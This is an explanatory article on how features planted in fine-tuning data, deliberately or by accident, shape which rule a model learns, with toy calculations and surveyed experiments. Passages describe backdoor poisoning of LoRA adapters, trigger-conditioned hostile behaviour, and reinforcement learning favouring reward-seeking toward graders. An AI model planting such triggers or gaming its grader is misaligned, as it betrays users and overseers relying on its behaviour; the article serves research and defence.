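# Steering what a fine-tuned model learns by planting easy features in its data

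## Features, shortcuts and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large, general body of data. In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model learns most of what it will later use about words, facts and style. A developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job, such as sorting customer complaints or answering tax questions. Each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants. The training program measures the error in the model's output, called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this process, often thousands of times.

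The loss depends only on a model's answers, so two models that give the same answers for different reasons have the same loss. With a small data set, several reasons would usually produce the right answers. Anyone who can add to the data or alter it may therefore have some influence over which reason the model uses. Much of the early research on this concerned accidental cases in image recognition. Attacks on language models, the protection of published work against unwanted training, and methods for keeping bad habits out of a model all depend on this influence.

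Here, a *feature* is any property of an input that a model can detect and base its output on, such as a word, a topic, a tone of voice or the texture of an animal's skin. The *intended feature* is the one the task is meant to teach. A *planted feature* is one someone adds to the training data so that it appears alongside a chosen label or behaviour.

### One data set, several rules

Suppose a developer wants a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and collects 1,000 reviews, half of each kind. Before training starts, someone inserts the word "Tuesday" into every positive review. No negative review contains it. The developer hopes the model will learn to call a review positive if the writer liked the film (the sentiment rule). But calling a review positive if it contains "Tuesday" (the word rule) fits the data just as well. So does calling it positive if it contains "Tuesday"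 and otherwise going by sentiment (the mixed rule).

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) created the same problem with pictures by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. Shape, location and a count of white pixels would each have sorted the pictures correctly. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved to other corners. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have relied on location, so what a network learns depends on its design as well as its data.

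Location was a *shortcut* in this experiment, meaning a feature that works on the training data but fails when it and the intended feature point to different answers. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that language models of the time also learned many shortcuts. Most of the models it covers had fewer than a billion parameters. When asked whether one sentence contradicts another, these models tended to answer "contradiction" whenever the sentences included a word such as "never" or "no". They had learned this from their training data, because people who write contradicting sentences for a data set often use negation.

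Models can also learn shortcuts in tasks other than classification. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and 90% of the preferred answers happen to contain an irrelevant year. The model may learn that answers containing years are better.

### What a test score leaves open

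Developers normally check a model on examples held back from training. In the film-review case, the developer might set aside 200 of the 1,000 reviews at random. Every positive review among the 200 contains "Tuesday", as in the rest of the collection, so a model that follows any of the three rules gets all 200 right. A larger test set drawn from the same collection would not help, because it would contain the same two kinds of review. Testing the model on the two kinds that the collection lacks, positive reviews without "Tuesday" and negative reviews with it, would help show which rule it follows.

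| Kind of review | In the data? | Sentiment rule | Word rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the word | Yes | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Negative, without the word | Yes | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Positive, without the word | No | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Negative, with the word | No | Negative | Positive | Positive |

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave the general problem its name. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good scores on held-out data. The paper's examples, from medical imaging to language processing, include models that scored alike but behaved very differently in use.

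Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. They propose a measure called shortcut bias, which turns the last two rows of the table into a number by averaging two failure rates. The first, reliance on the word, is how often the model gives different labels to pairs of reviews that differ in the word but share the same sentiment. The second, neglect of sentiment, is how often it gives the same label to pairs that match on the word but differ in sentiment. If all four kinds of review are equally common, the bias is 1 for the word rule, 0.5 for the mixed rule and 0 for the sentiment rule. The bias is undefined on the developer's own 1,000 reviews, which contain no such pairs.

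In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment very close to the film-review example. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. They inserted a date into every training item of one class, then into every test item of both classes. There were 25,000 test items, the same number as in the film-review test set among their data. A model fine-tuned without dates put 14,003 test items in class 0 and 10,997 in class 1. A model trained with the date in class 0 put 24,686 items in class 0, and one trained with the date in class 1 put 24,488 in class 1.

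So these models were not following sentiment. But the count doesn't show whether they followed the word rule or the mixed rule, because every test item contained a date and the two rules differ only on positive reviews without a date.

The same researchers also tried a weaker intervention, adding dates to only half of the items in one class. They compared accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on a test set dated in the same way. A model that relied on dates alone would score 50% on the clean set and 75% on the dated one, a gap of 25 points. On film reviews with several dates each, their smallest model, with 22 million parameters, came fairly close, with a gap of 20 points when the added matrices were as small as LoRA allows. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, had a gap of under one point, so it must still have been using sentiment. Larger models did not always have small gaps, however,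 and one with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12 points. According to the paper's abstract, LoRA focuses "exclusively" on the planted item, but in this weaker setting that is roughly true only of some small models. Even a small gap does not rule out a harmful reliance on dates, because neither test set contained the dated negative reviews needed to test whether a date would override the sentiment.

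### Predictivity and availability

When several rules fit the training data, two distinct properties of the competing features largely determine which one the model learns.

*Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the right output in the training data. Classifying the reviews by whether they contain "Tuesday" gets all 1,000 right. If the planter had put the word into only half of the positive reviews, this rule would get 750 right, made up of the 500 negative reviews and 250 of the positive ones. If the planter had put it into all the positive reviews and 50 negative ones, the rule would get 950 right. Those 50 negative reviews would be *counterexamples*, training examples in which the planted feature appears without the output it otherwise goes with.

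*Availability* is how easily a model can extract and use a feature, regardless of how predictive the feature is. A fixed word is more available than sentiment, which is spread over the whole review and requires the model to account for negation, irony and, for example, praise for the costumes in a film the reviewer disliked.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's availability from its predictivity because predictivity alone could not explain which features networks used. For instance, image classifiers trained on a standard collection of photographs rely on texture more than shape, so they may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant. Using artificial data, on which they could formally measure availability, they found that networks sometimes preferred the more available feature even though it was less predictive. In an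 earlier study, *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made two features equally predictive and found that the one that was easier to read off the untrained network was represented much better after training.

That last result matters for fine-tuning because a pretrained model has already learned a great deal. It may detect sentiment almost as easily as a particular word, in which case the planted feature has little or no advantage. Researchers can measure how easily a given model detects a feature, called the feature's extractability, by how few bits a simple probe needs to learn to detect it.

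Pretraining also widens the choice of features to plant. In the date experiments, different reviews received different dates, and Mateos Salles (2026) concludes in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* that the models had learned the general idea of a date. Country names, which have no common spelling, also worked, but less well. With one insertion per review and the smallest LoRA matrices, the gap between test sets with and without the insertion was 4.2 points for dates and 0.7 for country names in one mid-sized model. With the largest matrices tried, the gaps were 3.6 and 3.0 points. Predictivity probably contributes to the difference along with availability, since ordinary reviews of both classes mention countries and hardly any contain a date written out in digits.

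Whoever prepares the data thus has considerable control over a planted feature. They set its predictivity by choosing how many examples carry it, and they largely determine its availability by choosing which feature to plant. They have less control over the availability of the *intended* feature, which depends mostly on the pretrained model, usually made by somebody else.

### Who plants features

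In the running example, an attacker could be a film studio's agent who slips doctored reviews into a public data set so that a model trained on it classifies any review containing the word as praise. The agent needs the model to follow the mixed rule, because people won't keep using a classifier that fails on ordinary reviews. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a *backdoor*, meaning that a planted trigger switches it on while the model otherwise acts normally. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) showed in experiments that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into an adapter, the small file that LoRA produces. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one into a model after at most a quick check.

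A data owner may want training to fail. Suppose a website objects to companies copying its reviews. If it plants the word in them, visitors can read the reviews as before, but a model trained on the copies may learn the word and do badly on reviews from anywhere else. Data altered in this way is called *unlearnable examples*. The owner needs the model to learn the word rule, because a model with the mixed rule would still handle clean reviews well. The attacker wants the mixed rule, even if both planted the same word.

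A curator with flawed data may want the model to learn everything except the flaw. One method is *inoculation prompting*, which two research groups described in October 2025. The planted feature is an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, which the curator adds to the training prompts and leaves out when the model is in use.

A developer can also plant a feature without meaning to. Companies assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate collections, each with its own patterns of phrasing and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace a range of odd behaviours to such patterns. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Something in the form of the question had apparently triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

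Mateos Salles argues that deliberate poisoning and accidental correlations lead a model to rely on the wrong feature in much the same way. Evidence about accidental correlations is therefore relevant to attacks, although an attacker can deliberately choose the most effective feature.

### What "deciding what the model learns" can mean

These people are after different results, and a claim that someone can "decide what the model learns" needs to specify which one.

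*Displacement* means that the model relies on the planted feature instead of the intended one, as with the word rule. It is easily confused with a milder result, in which the model uses both features, and both results can occur in the same model. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about videos. The shortcut, which nobody planted, is to answer from the wording of the question without using the video. On one test, fine-tuning improved accuracy with the video by more than it improved accuracy from the text alone, so the model had learned to use the shortcut alongside the video. On another, accuracy from the text alone rose by 17 points but accuracy with the video only matched the original model's, so the shortcut had displaced much of what the model used to take from the video.

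*Conditional behaviour* is behaviour that a model shows only, or mostly, when a cue from its training is present. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced a clear case to test defences against it. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without one. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code can also make a model hostile in general conversation. This model gave hostile answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The secure examples taught it what to do when the cue was missing. Positive reviews without "Tuesday" would have the same effect in the film data. With enough of them, the word rule no longer fits, while the mixed rule still does. A planter can therefore push towards either rule by choosing how many examples to leave unmarked.

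The curator wants to keep an unwanted trait from becoming the model's default. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an instruction in the prompt to always speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested a case closer to the film example. In its training data, every restaurant review that mentioned ambience had a high score and every other review had a low one. The researchers told the model during training to score ambience reviews higher, then tested it without that instruction on reviews where the pattern was reversed. With the best wording of the instruction, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost because of the skewed data.

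However, the trait does not necessarily disappear. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues used inoculation to keep a model trained on insecure code from becoming hostile in general. Some prompts still made the model hostile, including a plain statement that it writes insecure code, even though that statement had never appeared in its training. The curator's result may be close to the attacker's, a behaviour tied to a cue, except that the curator picks a cue that ordinary users are unlikely to type.

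## Why the easier feature wins in mathematical models

In the film-review data, the sentiment rule and the word rule both fit every example, so the loss does not determine which one a model learns. That must depend on the path training takes from its starting point. Researchers have worked out this path for models far simpler than a language model, and the simplest useful case has two features and two weights.

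### Two features and two weights

A simple example represents each review by two numbers. The intended feature is +1 if the writer liked the film and −1 if not. The planted feature always has the same sign but is four times as large, +4 or −4, to represent its greater availability. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the two products. Its target is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The loss is the squared difference between output and target, and both weights start at zero.

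Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the current error and to the number that the weight multiplies. If a small first step on a positive review raises the intended weight to 0.01, it raises the planted weight to 0.04. The intended feature then adds 0.01 to the output, and the planted feature adds 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The planted feature's larger scale makes its weight grow faster and also makes the same weight add more to the output. The ratio of 16 to 1 holds at every later step, so when the output reaches its target and training stops, 16/17 of the output comes from the planted feature.

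If a negative review contains the planted word, the planted feature contributes +0.94 and the intended feature −0.06, so this model classifies the review as positive.

A pretrained model may already use the intended feature before fine-tuning begins. If that feature supplies 0.8 of the output, an error of only 0.2 remains, and the planted feature takes 0.2 × 16/17 of the output, or about 0.19. The model then gets the same conflicting review right.

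| Starting point | Share from the planted feature | Share from the intended feature | Output on a negative review with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.94 | 0.06 | +0.88 (wrong) |
| 0.8 from the intended feature | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.62 (right) |

With squared loss, the planted feature can supply only the part of the output that is still missing. If the intended feature already supplies half the output, the planted feature cannot outweigh it at any scale, even 1,000.

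Pretraining can also help without giving the intended feature a head start. If a developer attaches an untrained output layer to a pretrained model, the model's first answers are useless however well it represents sentiment internally. In the two-weight model, a good internal representation corresponds to a larger scale for the intended feature. At a scale of 4, the two features would share the output equally, and at 8, the intended feature would account for 64/80, or 0.8, of it. A language model that can already sort reviews when asked probably has both a head start and a good internal representation.

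### When the error runs out

The head start helps because training responds only to the error that remains. A planted feature that quickly removes most of the error therefore leaves little to drive the learning of other features. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) studied this effect under the name *gradient starvation*. Hermann and colleagues summarise it as training that captures some predictive features but misses other relevant ones. Pezeshki and colleagues defined a feature's "strength" to determine which features are likely to dominate. Hermann and colleagues object that this measure mixes predictivity with availability, so it can't show which of the two gave a feature its advantage.

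The 2021 analysis concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, which depends on the probability the model gives the right answer. With two possible labels, the update from each example is proportional to the probability the model still gives the wrong one. That probability is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the right label, so the update becomes fifty times smaller.

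With cross-entropy, however, the error never reaches zero, so a head start is less secure than with squared loss. Suppose that, of the same two features, the intended one alone makes the pretrained model 69% confident of the right label. The planted feature matches the intended one's influence once training has raised that confidence to 85%, and after that the model errs whenever the two conflict. If the model starts at 98%, the planted feature doesn't catch up until confidence reaches 99.98%, which takes about 77 times as much training as a model starting from zero would need to reach 98%. A head start therefore only delays the switch to the planted feature, though a short fine-tuning run may end long before the switch happens. Inoculation prompting may work in a related way, since an instruction that already produces the unwanted trait leaves less error for training to remove.

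In these calculations, the intended feature never becomes weaker than it was at the start. Trained image networks can lose a feature they had already learned, and a model with two fixed inputs cannot reproduce that loss.

### Noise and counterexamples

So far, both features have matched the label perfectly, so infinitely many pairs of weights give zero loss. The starting point and the scale together determine which pair the model learns.

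Counterexamples remove that freedom. Suppose the planter also puts "Tuesday" into 50 of the 500 negative reviews. Zero loss then requires a weight of 1 on the intended feature and 0 on the planted one. Scale doesn't change this solution, and gradient descent will eventually reach it.

Training may take a long time to correct the model's reliance on the planted feature. In the two-weight model, training first settles into a state where the planted feature contributes 0.87 and the intended feature 0.05, and the model gets all 50 counterexamples wrong. The correction then proceeds about 93 times more slowly than the first stage. With only one counterexample among the 1,000 reviews, it would be about 4,500 times slower. A fine-tuning run that goes through its data only a few times could stop well before the correction is complete.

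### Simulations with known predictivity and availability

In the artificial data that Hermann and colleagues created, neither feature predicted the label perfectly. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for each feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is positive when the label is +1 and equally far below zero when it is −1. Predictivity is the probability that the number's sign matches the label, so it depends only on how far the mean is from zero. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, which the intended feature had in all the simulations.

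The researchers could then vary availability separately, in two ways. *Amplification* multiplies a feature, as the factor of 4 did above, before it enters the input, which is a list of 100 numbers. *Nesting* passes the feature through layers of a random network, which loses no information but makes the feature harder to extract because the model has to undo the scrambling.

Even an ideal classifier would use the planted feature somewhat, because it also carries information about the label. With a predictivity of 0.85 for the planted feature and the correlation the researchers chose, the ideal classifier gives it about 40% as much weight as the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the planted feature minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it. To measure reliance, they gave each model 900 inputs that evenly covered the combinations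 of the two feature values, and compared how closely the answers followed the sign of each feature. Li and colleagues use the term "shortcut bias" for a different measure.

When both features were equally predictive (0.9), the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on a feature even if it was less predictive. When the planted feature had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the intended one, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. Nesting the intended feature more deeply than the planted one also increased the bias.

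Linear models, by contrast, showed little bias. This is compatible with the 16/17 result because both features here are noisy and neither duplicates the other. Amplifying a feature multiplies its noise along with its signal, so it doesn't make the feature more informative, and a linear model can cancel the amplification with a smaller weight. As with the counterexamples, only one combination of weights fits best, and it gives the same answers however much a feature is amplified.

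A single hidden layer with a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, was enough to restore the bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in the hidden layer adds the two features before applying the function. If one feature is 64 times as large as the other, it almost entirely determines which units are active, and later weights can't simply cancel that effect.

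The researchers found similar behaviour in image networks. They drew a circle and a square in each picture, and the colour of each shape carried one of the features. A standard network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They also tested photographs of birds whose background usually matched the type of bird. The network was more sensitive to the background than an ideal classifier would be, and its accuracy on mismatched pictures improved when the researchers removed patches of the background or its colour. The effect also appeared in networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so pretraining does not always give the intended feature enough of an advantage.

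### What a network learns first

Hermann and colleagues also derived the bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant and determines the course of training. The kernel breaks down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it.

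In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the learned function is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and mean. To match the influence of an intended feature with a predictivity of 0.9, a planted feature with a predictivity of 0.85 needs 1.24 times the amplification, and one with a predictivity of 0.6 needs about five times. These thresholds give the direction of the bias but not its size. The derivation assumes very little noise and uses a simplified version of the kernel, and the two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative.

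For linear networks, the corresponding theorem gives no difference in sensitivity. This is consistent with the 16/17 result because the researchers measured sensitivity by rescaling a feature while keeping the eigenfunctions fixed. Their linear network has only one relevant eigenfunction, so rescaling changes the size of the output but not the split between the features. With the numbers from the two-weight example, that eigenfunction itself gives the planted feature 16/17 of the output.

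A feature can also have a large eigenvalue because it is common. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The larger a cluster, the larger the eigenvalue of the direction that points to it, and the faster the network learns that direction.

The advantage can last after training has finished. For example, suppose two clusters have opposite labels and lie at right angles to each other, each at distance 1 from the origin, with 90% of the data in one and 10% in the other. The target size is 1 for both. If the average variance within the clusters is 0.1, Lim and colleagues' formula gives an output of 0.9 at the centre of the large cluster and 0.5, with the opposite sign, at the centre of the small one. If the variance is close to zero, both outputs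 are close to 1 in size. Noise therefore makes the result depend on how common each kind of example is, because the best overall fit gives more weight to common examples.

Shortcuts may also arise because classifiers tend towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Lim and colleagues found that the preference for shortcuts can persist even when training controls the margin, so this cannot be the only cause. They also found that, in a small nonlinear image network on a task about hair colour, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair.

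The training method also affects which feature wins. Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits and found that it learned the colour, which was the shortcut, quickly, while the digit's shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the bias towards colour, and using smaller batches of examples for each update reduced it. In their theory, updates computed from the whole data set favour the shortcut, and updates from small random batches favour the intended feature. The proof assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature, which may not hold in practice. But if the result carries over, two developers who train on the same planted data with different batch sizes could produce models that learn different rules.

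### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The theory therefore deals with traits of the answers, such as length or tone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. The paper substitutes reward for reproductive success.

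Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 50 of them earn a reward. Of the rewarded answers, 40 mention a year, compared with 20 of the others. If training kept only the rewarded answers, the share that mention a year would rise from 60% to 80%, even though the reward had nothing to do with years. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows the same effect in a simulation. Every run used the same reward function, and only the trait's relation to the hidden quality that earned the reward varied. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively.

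The starting model also matters, because training can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces. In a simple choice between two behaviours, the average push towards the better one is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the model already shows it. A behaviour that appears in 1% of answers gets about one twenty-fifth of the push it would get at 50%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics".

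In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, which researchers had mostly debated in qualitative terms. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, which means working out what the grader wants and supplying it. This can earn reward in every task, whereas a trick that fools one coding test is useless elsewhere. More varied data may therefore remove narrow shortcuts but strengthen reward-seeking.

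A toy model in the online post *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. When starting probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

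Tests on real models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a reinforcement-learning run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Whether reinforcement learning strengthens this trait may depend on the model or on the details of its training.

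### From small models to large ones

The kernel results assume that a network's internal features stay fixed while training adjusts how much it uses each one. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) point out that fine-tuning can also create features, which kernel analyses of fine-tuning do not capture. They studied a small network that had learned all but one of the features a task required. Fine-tuning added the missing feature and left the others intact, and the number of examples it needed did not depend on how many features the network already had. The same number of examples was not enough for a network with random starting weights.

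Their proof requires the output layer to learn far faster than the hidden layer. When all layers learn at the same rate, fine-tuning can change the pretrained features considerably. The task also differs from the film-review problem because its correct answers depend on every feature, so learning the new one doesn't make the old ones unnecessary. In the film-review problem the planted word is redundant, and the result doesn't show whether the model would keep using sentiment alongside it.

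It is also unclear what number should represent availability in a large language model. The researchers chose the amplification in their simulations, but for features such as the word "Tuesday" or the sentiment of a review, it depends on the pretrained model. That model may represent sentiment in many overlapping ways instead of as one number with bell-shaped noise. Applying the two-weight calculation would require knowing the extractability of each feature, how much the model already uses the intended feature when it answers, how long the fine-tuning will run, and how many counterexamples the data contain.

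## Experiments in which both competing features are known

Applying the two-weight calculation to a language model requires measuring how available each feature is to that model. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) did this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* for pairs of features they had chosen. They measured how easily a pretrained model could detect each feature, fine-tuned the model on data in which the two usually occurred together, and worked out how many counterexamples it needed before it stopped relying on the planted feature.

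A puzzle about BERT, then a widely used language model, prompted the work. Other researchers had shown that a simple classifier could identify who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations, with over 90% accuracy. Yet a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another would classify "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge", apparently because the words are the same. So a model can represent a feature well and still not use it. Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a model uses the intended feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with its rival, and on how much evidence the training data contain against the rival.

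### Extractability in bits

A probe is a classifier trained to detect one feature. Its final accuracy is a poor measure of how easy the feature is to detect, because two probes may both reach 99% even if one needed a hundred times as many examples as the other. Lovering and colleagues therefore used description length, which also reflects how many examples a probe needs.

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver, for each of many sentences that both already have, whether a feature is present. Without compression, each label takes one bit. But the two can train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probes' predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.014 bits if p is 99% and 6.6 bits if p is 1%. The description length is the total number of bits for all the labels. If the probe learns the feature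 from a few examples, nearly all the later labels take a small fraction of a bit each, so the total is small.

The researchers first tried this on a small recurrent network and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The planted feature was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to describe. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1 (0.3 kilobits), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples. When the intended feature was that the first number equals the last, the description length was 398 kilobits, more than the 200 kilobits needed to send the labels uncompressed. It was this long because probes trained on the early batches often gave high probability to the wrong label. With this feature, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of its training data.

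### How many counterexamples a language model needs

With pretrained language models, the task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of the 20 feature pairs, the intended feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the planted feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. Both features are present in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence a counterexample, because the noun before the verb is still singular but the verb no longer agrees with its subject.

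Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and the share of counterexamples ranged from zero to 50%. For every model and feature pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share at which the model performed almost perfectly. They compared this share with the planted feature's description length divided by the intended feature's, a ratio that is above 1 when the intended feature is easier. The rank correlation between the share and the ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that the share always fell as the ratio rose. When the intended feature was clearly easier, models learned it without any counterexamples.

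Someone planting a feature controls one half of the ratio, the planted feature's description length. That length alone gave correlations of −0.71 for BERT, −0.73 for RoBERTa and −0.45 for GPT-2, nearly as strong as the ratio's, but only −0.27 for T5. The intended feature's description length alone was a weaker predictor for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 but a stronger one for T5, with a correlation of 0.48. With 20 pairs these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that the planted feature's description length is often the more important of the two.

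Within each feature pair, the training sets differed only in their share of counterexamples, so the experiment shows that counterexamples cause the model to drop the planted feature, and roughly how many it takes. The evidence on extractability is weaker because the pairs also differ in grammar, sentence length and much else. Lovering and colleagues say they have not established a causal link, and suggest testing for one by first training a model on something that makes a feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning it as before.

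A network can prefer an easy feature to a more predictive hard one, as in the simulations by Hermann and colleagues. A small network that Hermann and Lampinen trained preferred an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 to a hard one with 0.9. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) finds that networks move gradually from one feature to another as the training set grows.

Counterexamples can fail to rule out a stricter rule, and the language tests could not detect this. In the film-review data, 50 negative reviews with "Tuesday" rule out both the word rule and the mixed rule, but not the rule that a review is positive only if the writer liked the film *and* the review contains "Tuesday". A model with this strict rule fits all the training data but labels every positive review without the word as negative. Detecting the strict rule requires examples with the intended feature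 alone, and Lovering and colleagues found such sentences too difficult to generate. They could generate such examples for the number sequences, and there the networks with harder intended features did fail on them. The "almost perfect" results in the language experiments therefore cover only three of the four kinds of example.

### The same test with rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-2 the opening words of film reviews to complete, and a separate model scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature, and for negative text if it didn't.

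| Intended feature | Planted feature | Planted ÷ intended description length | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyphen at the start | An even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | An opening "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| A high rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| An even number of spaces near the start | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |

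The harder the intended feature was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it earned a high reward on prompts with the planted feature alone. The first and last rows show this most clearly, because they use nearly the same two features with the roles swapped. The middle two rows are weaker evidence for the ordering, because their ratios each have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are too close to distinguish with confidence.

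Cruz and colleagues think that at a share of 0.5, GPT-2 may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which earns the full reward on the counterexamples without detecting any feature. Only a quarter of the training prompts contain the intended feature at that share, and the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. So 0.5 is probably not the share at which GPT-2 learned to count spaces.

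The researchers also tested prompts with the intended feature alone. In the rating task, GPT-2 did better on these prompts as the share of counterexamples rose. In most of the other tasks with hard intended features, its performance didn't improve, which is what the strict rule would produce. The results exclude runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature.

### Losing a feature the network already had

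Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023), in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, started with networks that had already learned the task, unlike the models in the preceding experiments. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 160 passes through the data, until the networks classified every training image correctly. Then they added a small square to each image, with a different colour for each class, and trained for another 160 passes. Accuracy on test images without the squares fell to chance. The same happened to networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, after training on marked images from ten of its classes.

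The researchers call this *feature erosion*, and it is the strongest form of displacement. The network stopped recognising clean photographs, which it would still have done if it had only added the square to what it already knew. Representations changed in almost every layer, and the second layer alone now carried enough information to classify the marked images about as well as the whole network did. When the researchers removed the squares and trained on the original photographs again, the network learned more slowly than an untrained one and ended up less accurate after the same amount of training. Hermann and Lampinen had seen a milder form of erosion. After training on pictures in which colour and shape both gave the label, shape was harder to read from some layers than it had been before any training.

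Masarczyk and colleagues also marked only some of the images. Forgetting increased with the share of marked images, though not in proportion, and they report that even modest shares caused it. This is surprising because a network that dropped its old features should get the unmarked training images wrong. A possible explanation is that the network memorises those images individually, which would keep its error on them low without preserving the features it needs for new images.

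The network changes even though it makes no errors, partly because cross-entropy stays above zero at perfect accuracy and the square is an easy way to reduce it further. This explains why the network learns the square but not why the photographs' own features disappear, since in the two-weight model the intended feature keeps its weight while the planted one catches up.

A restarted learning rate could account for that. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, which developers usually reduce as training goes on. Masarczyk and colleagues kept the same settings for the second stage, which implies that the steps became large again. Large steps would disturb finely adjusted weights and bring some error back, and the network could then remove that error by relying on the square, which was now the easiest option. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would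 have a similar effect if they used it, because the loss would no longer do much to maintain the old features. The paper doesn't test any of these explanations. Repeating the second stage with squares of random colours would be a good control. If accuracy on clean images survived, the restart alone could not be the cause.

Fine-tuning a language model usually involves a few passes with small steps, which leaves less opportunity for this kind of damage than 160 passes do.

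### Planted patterns in answers

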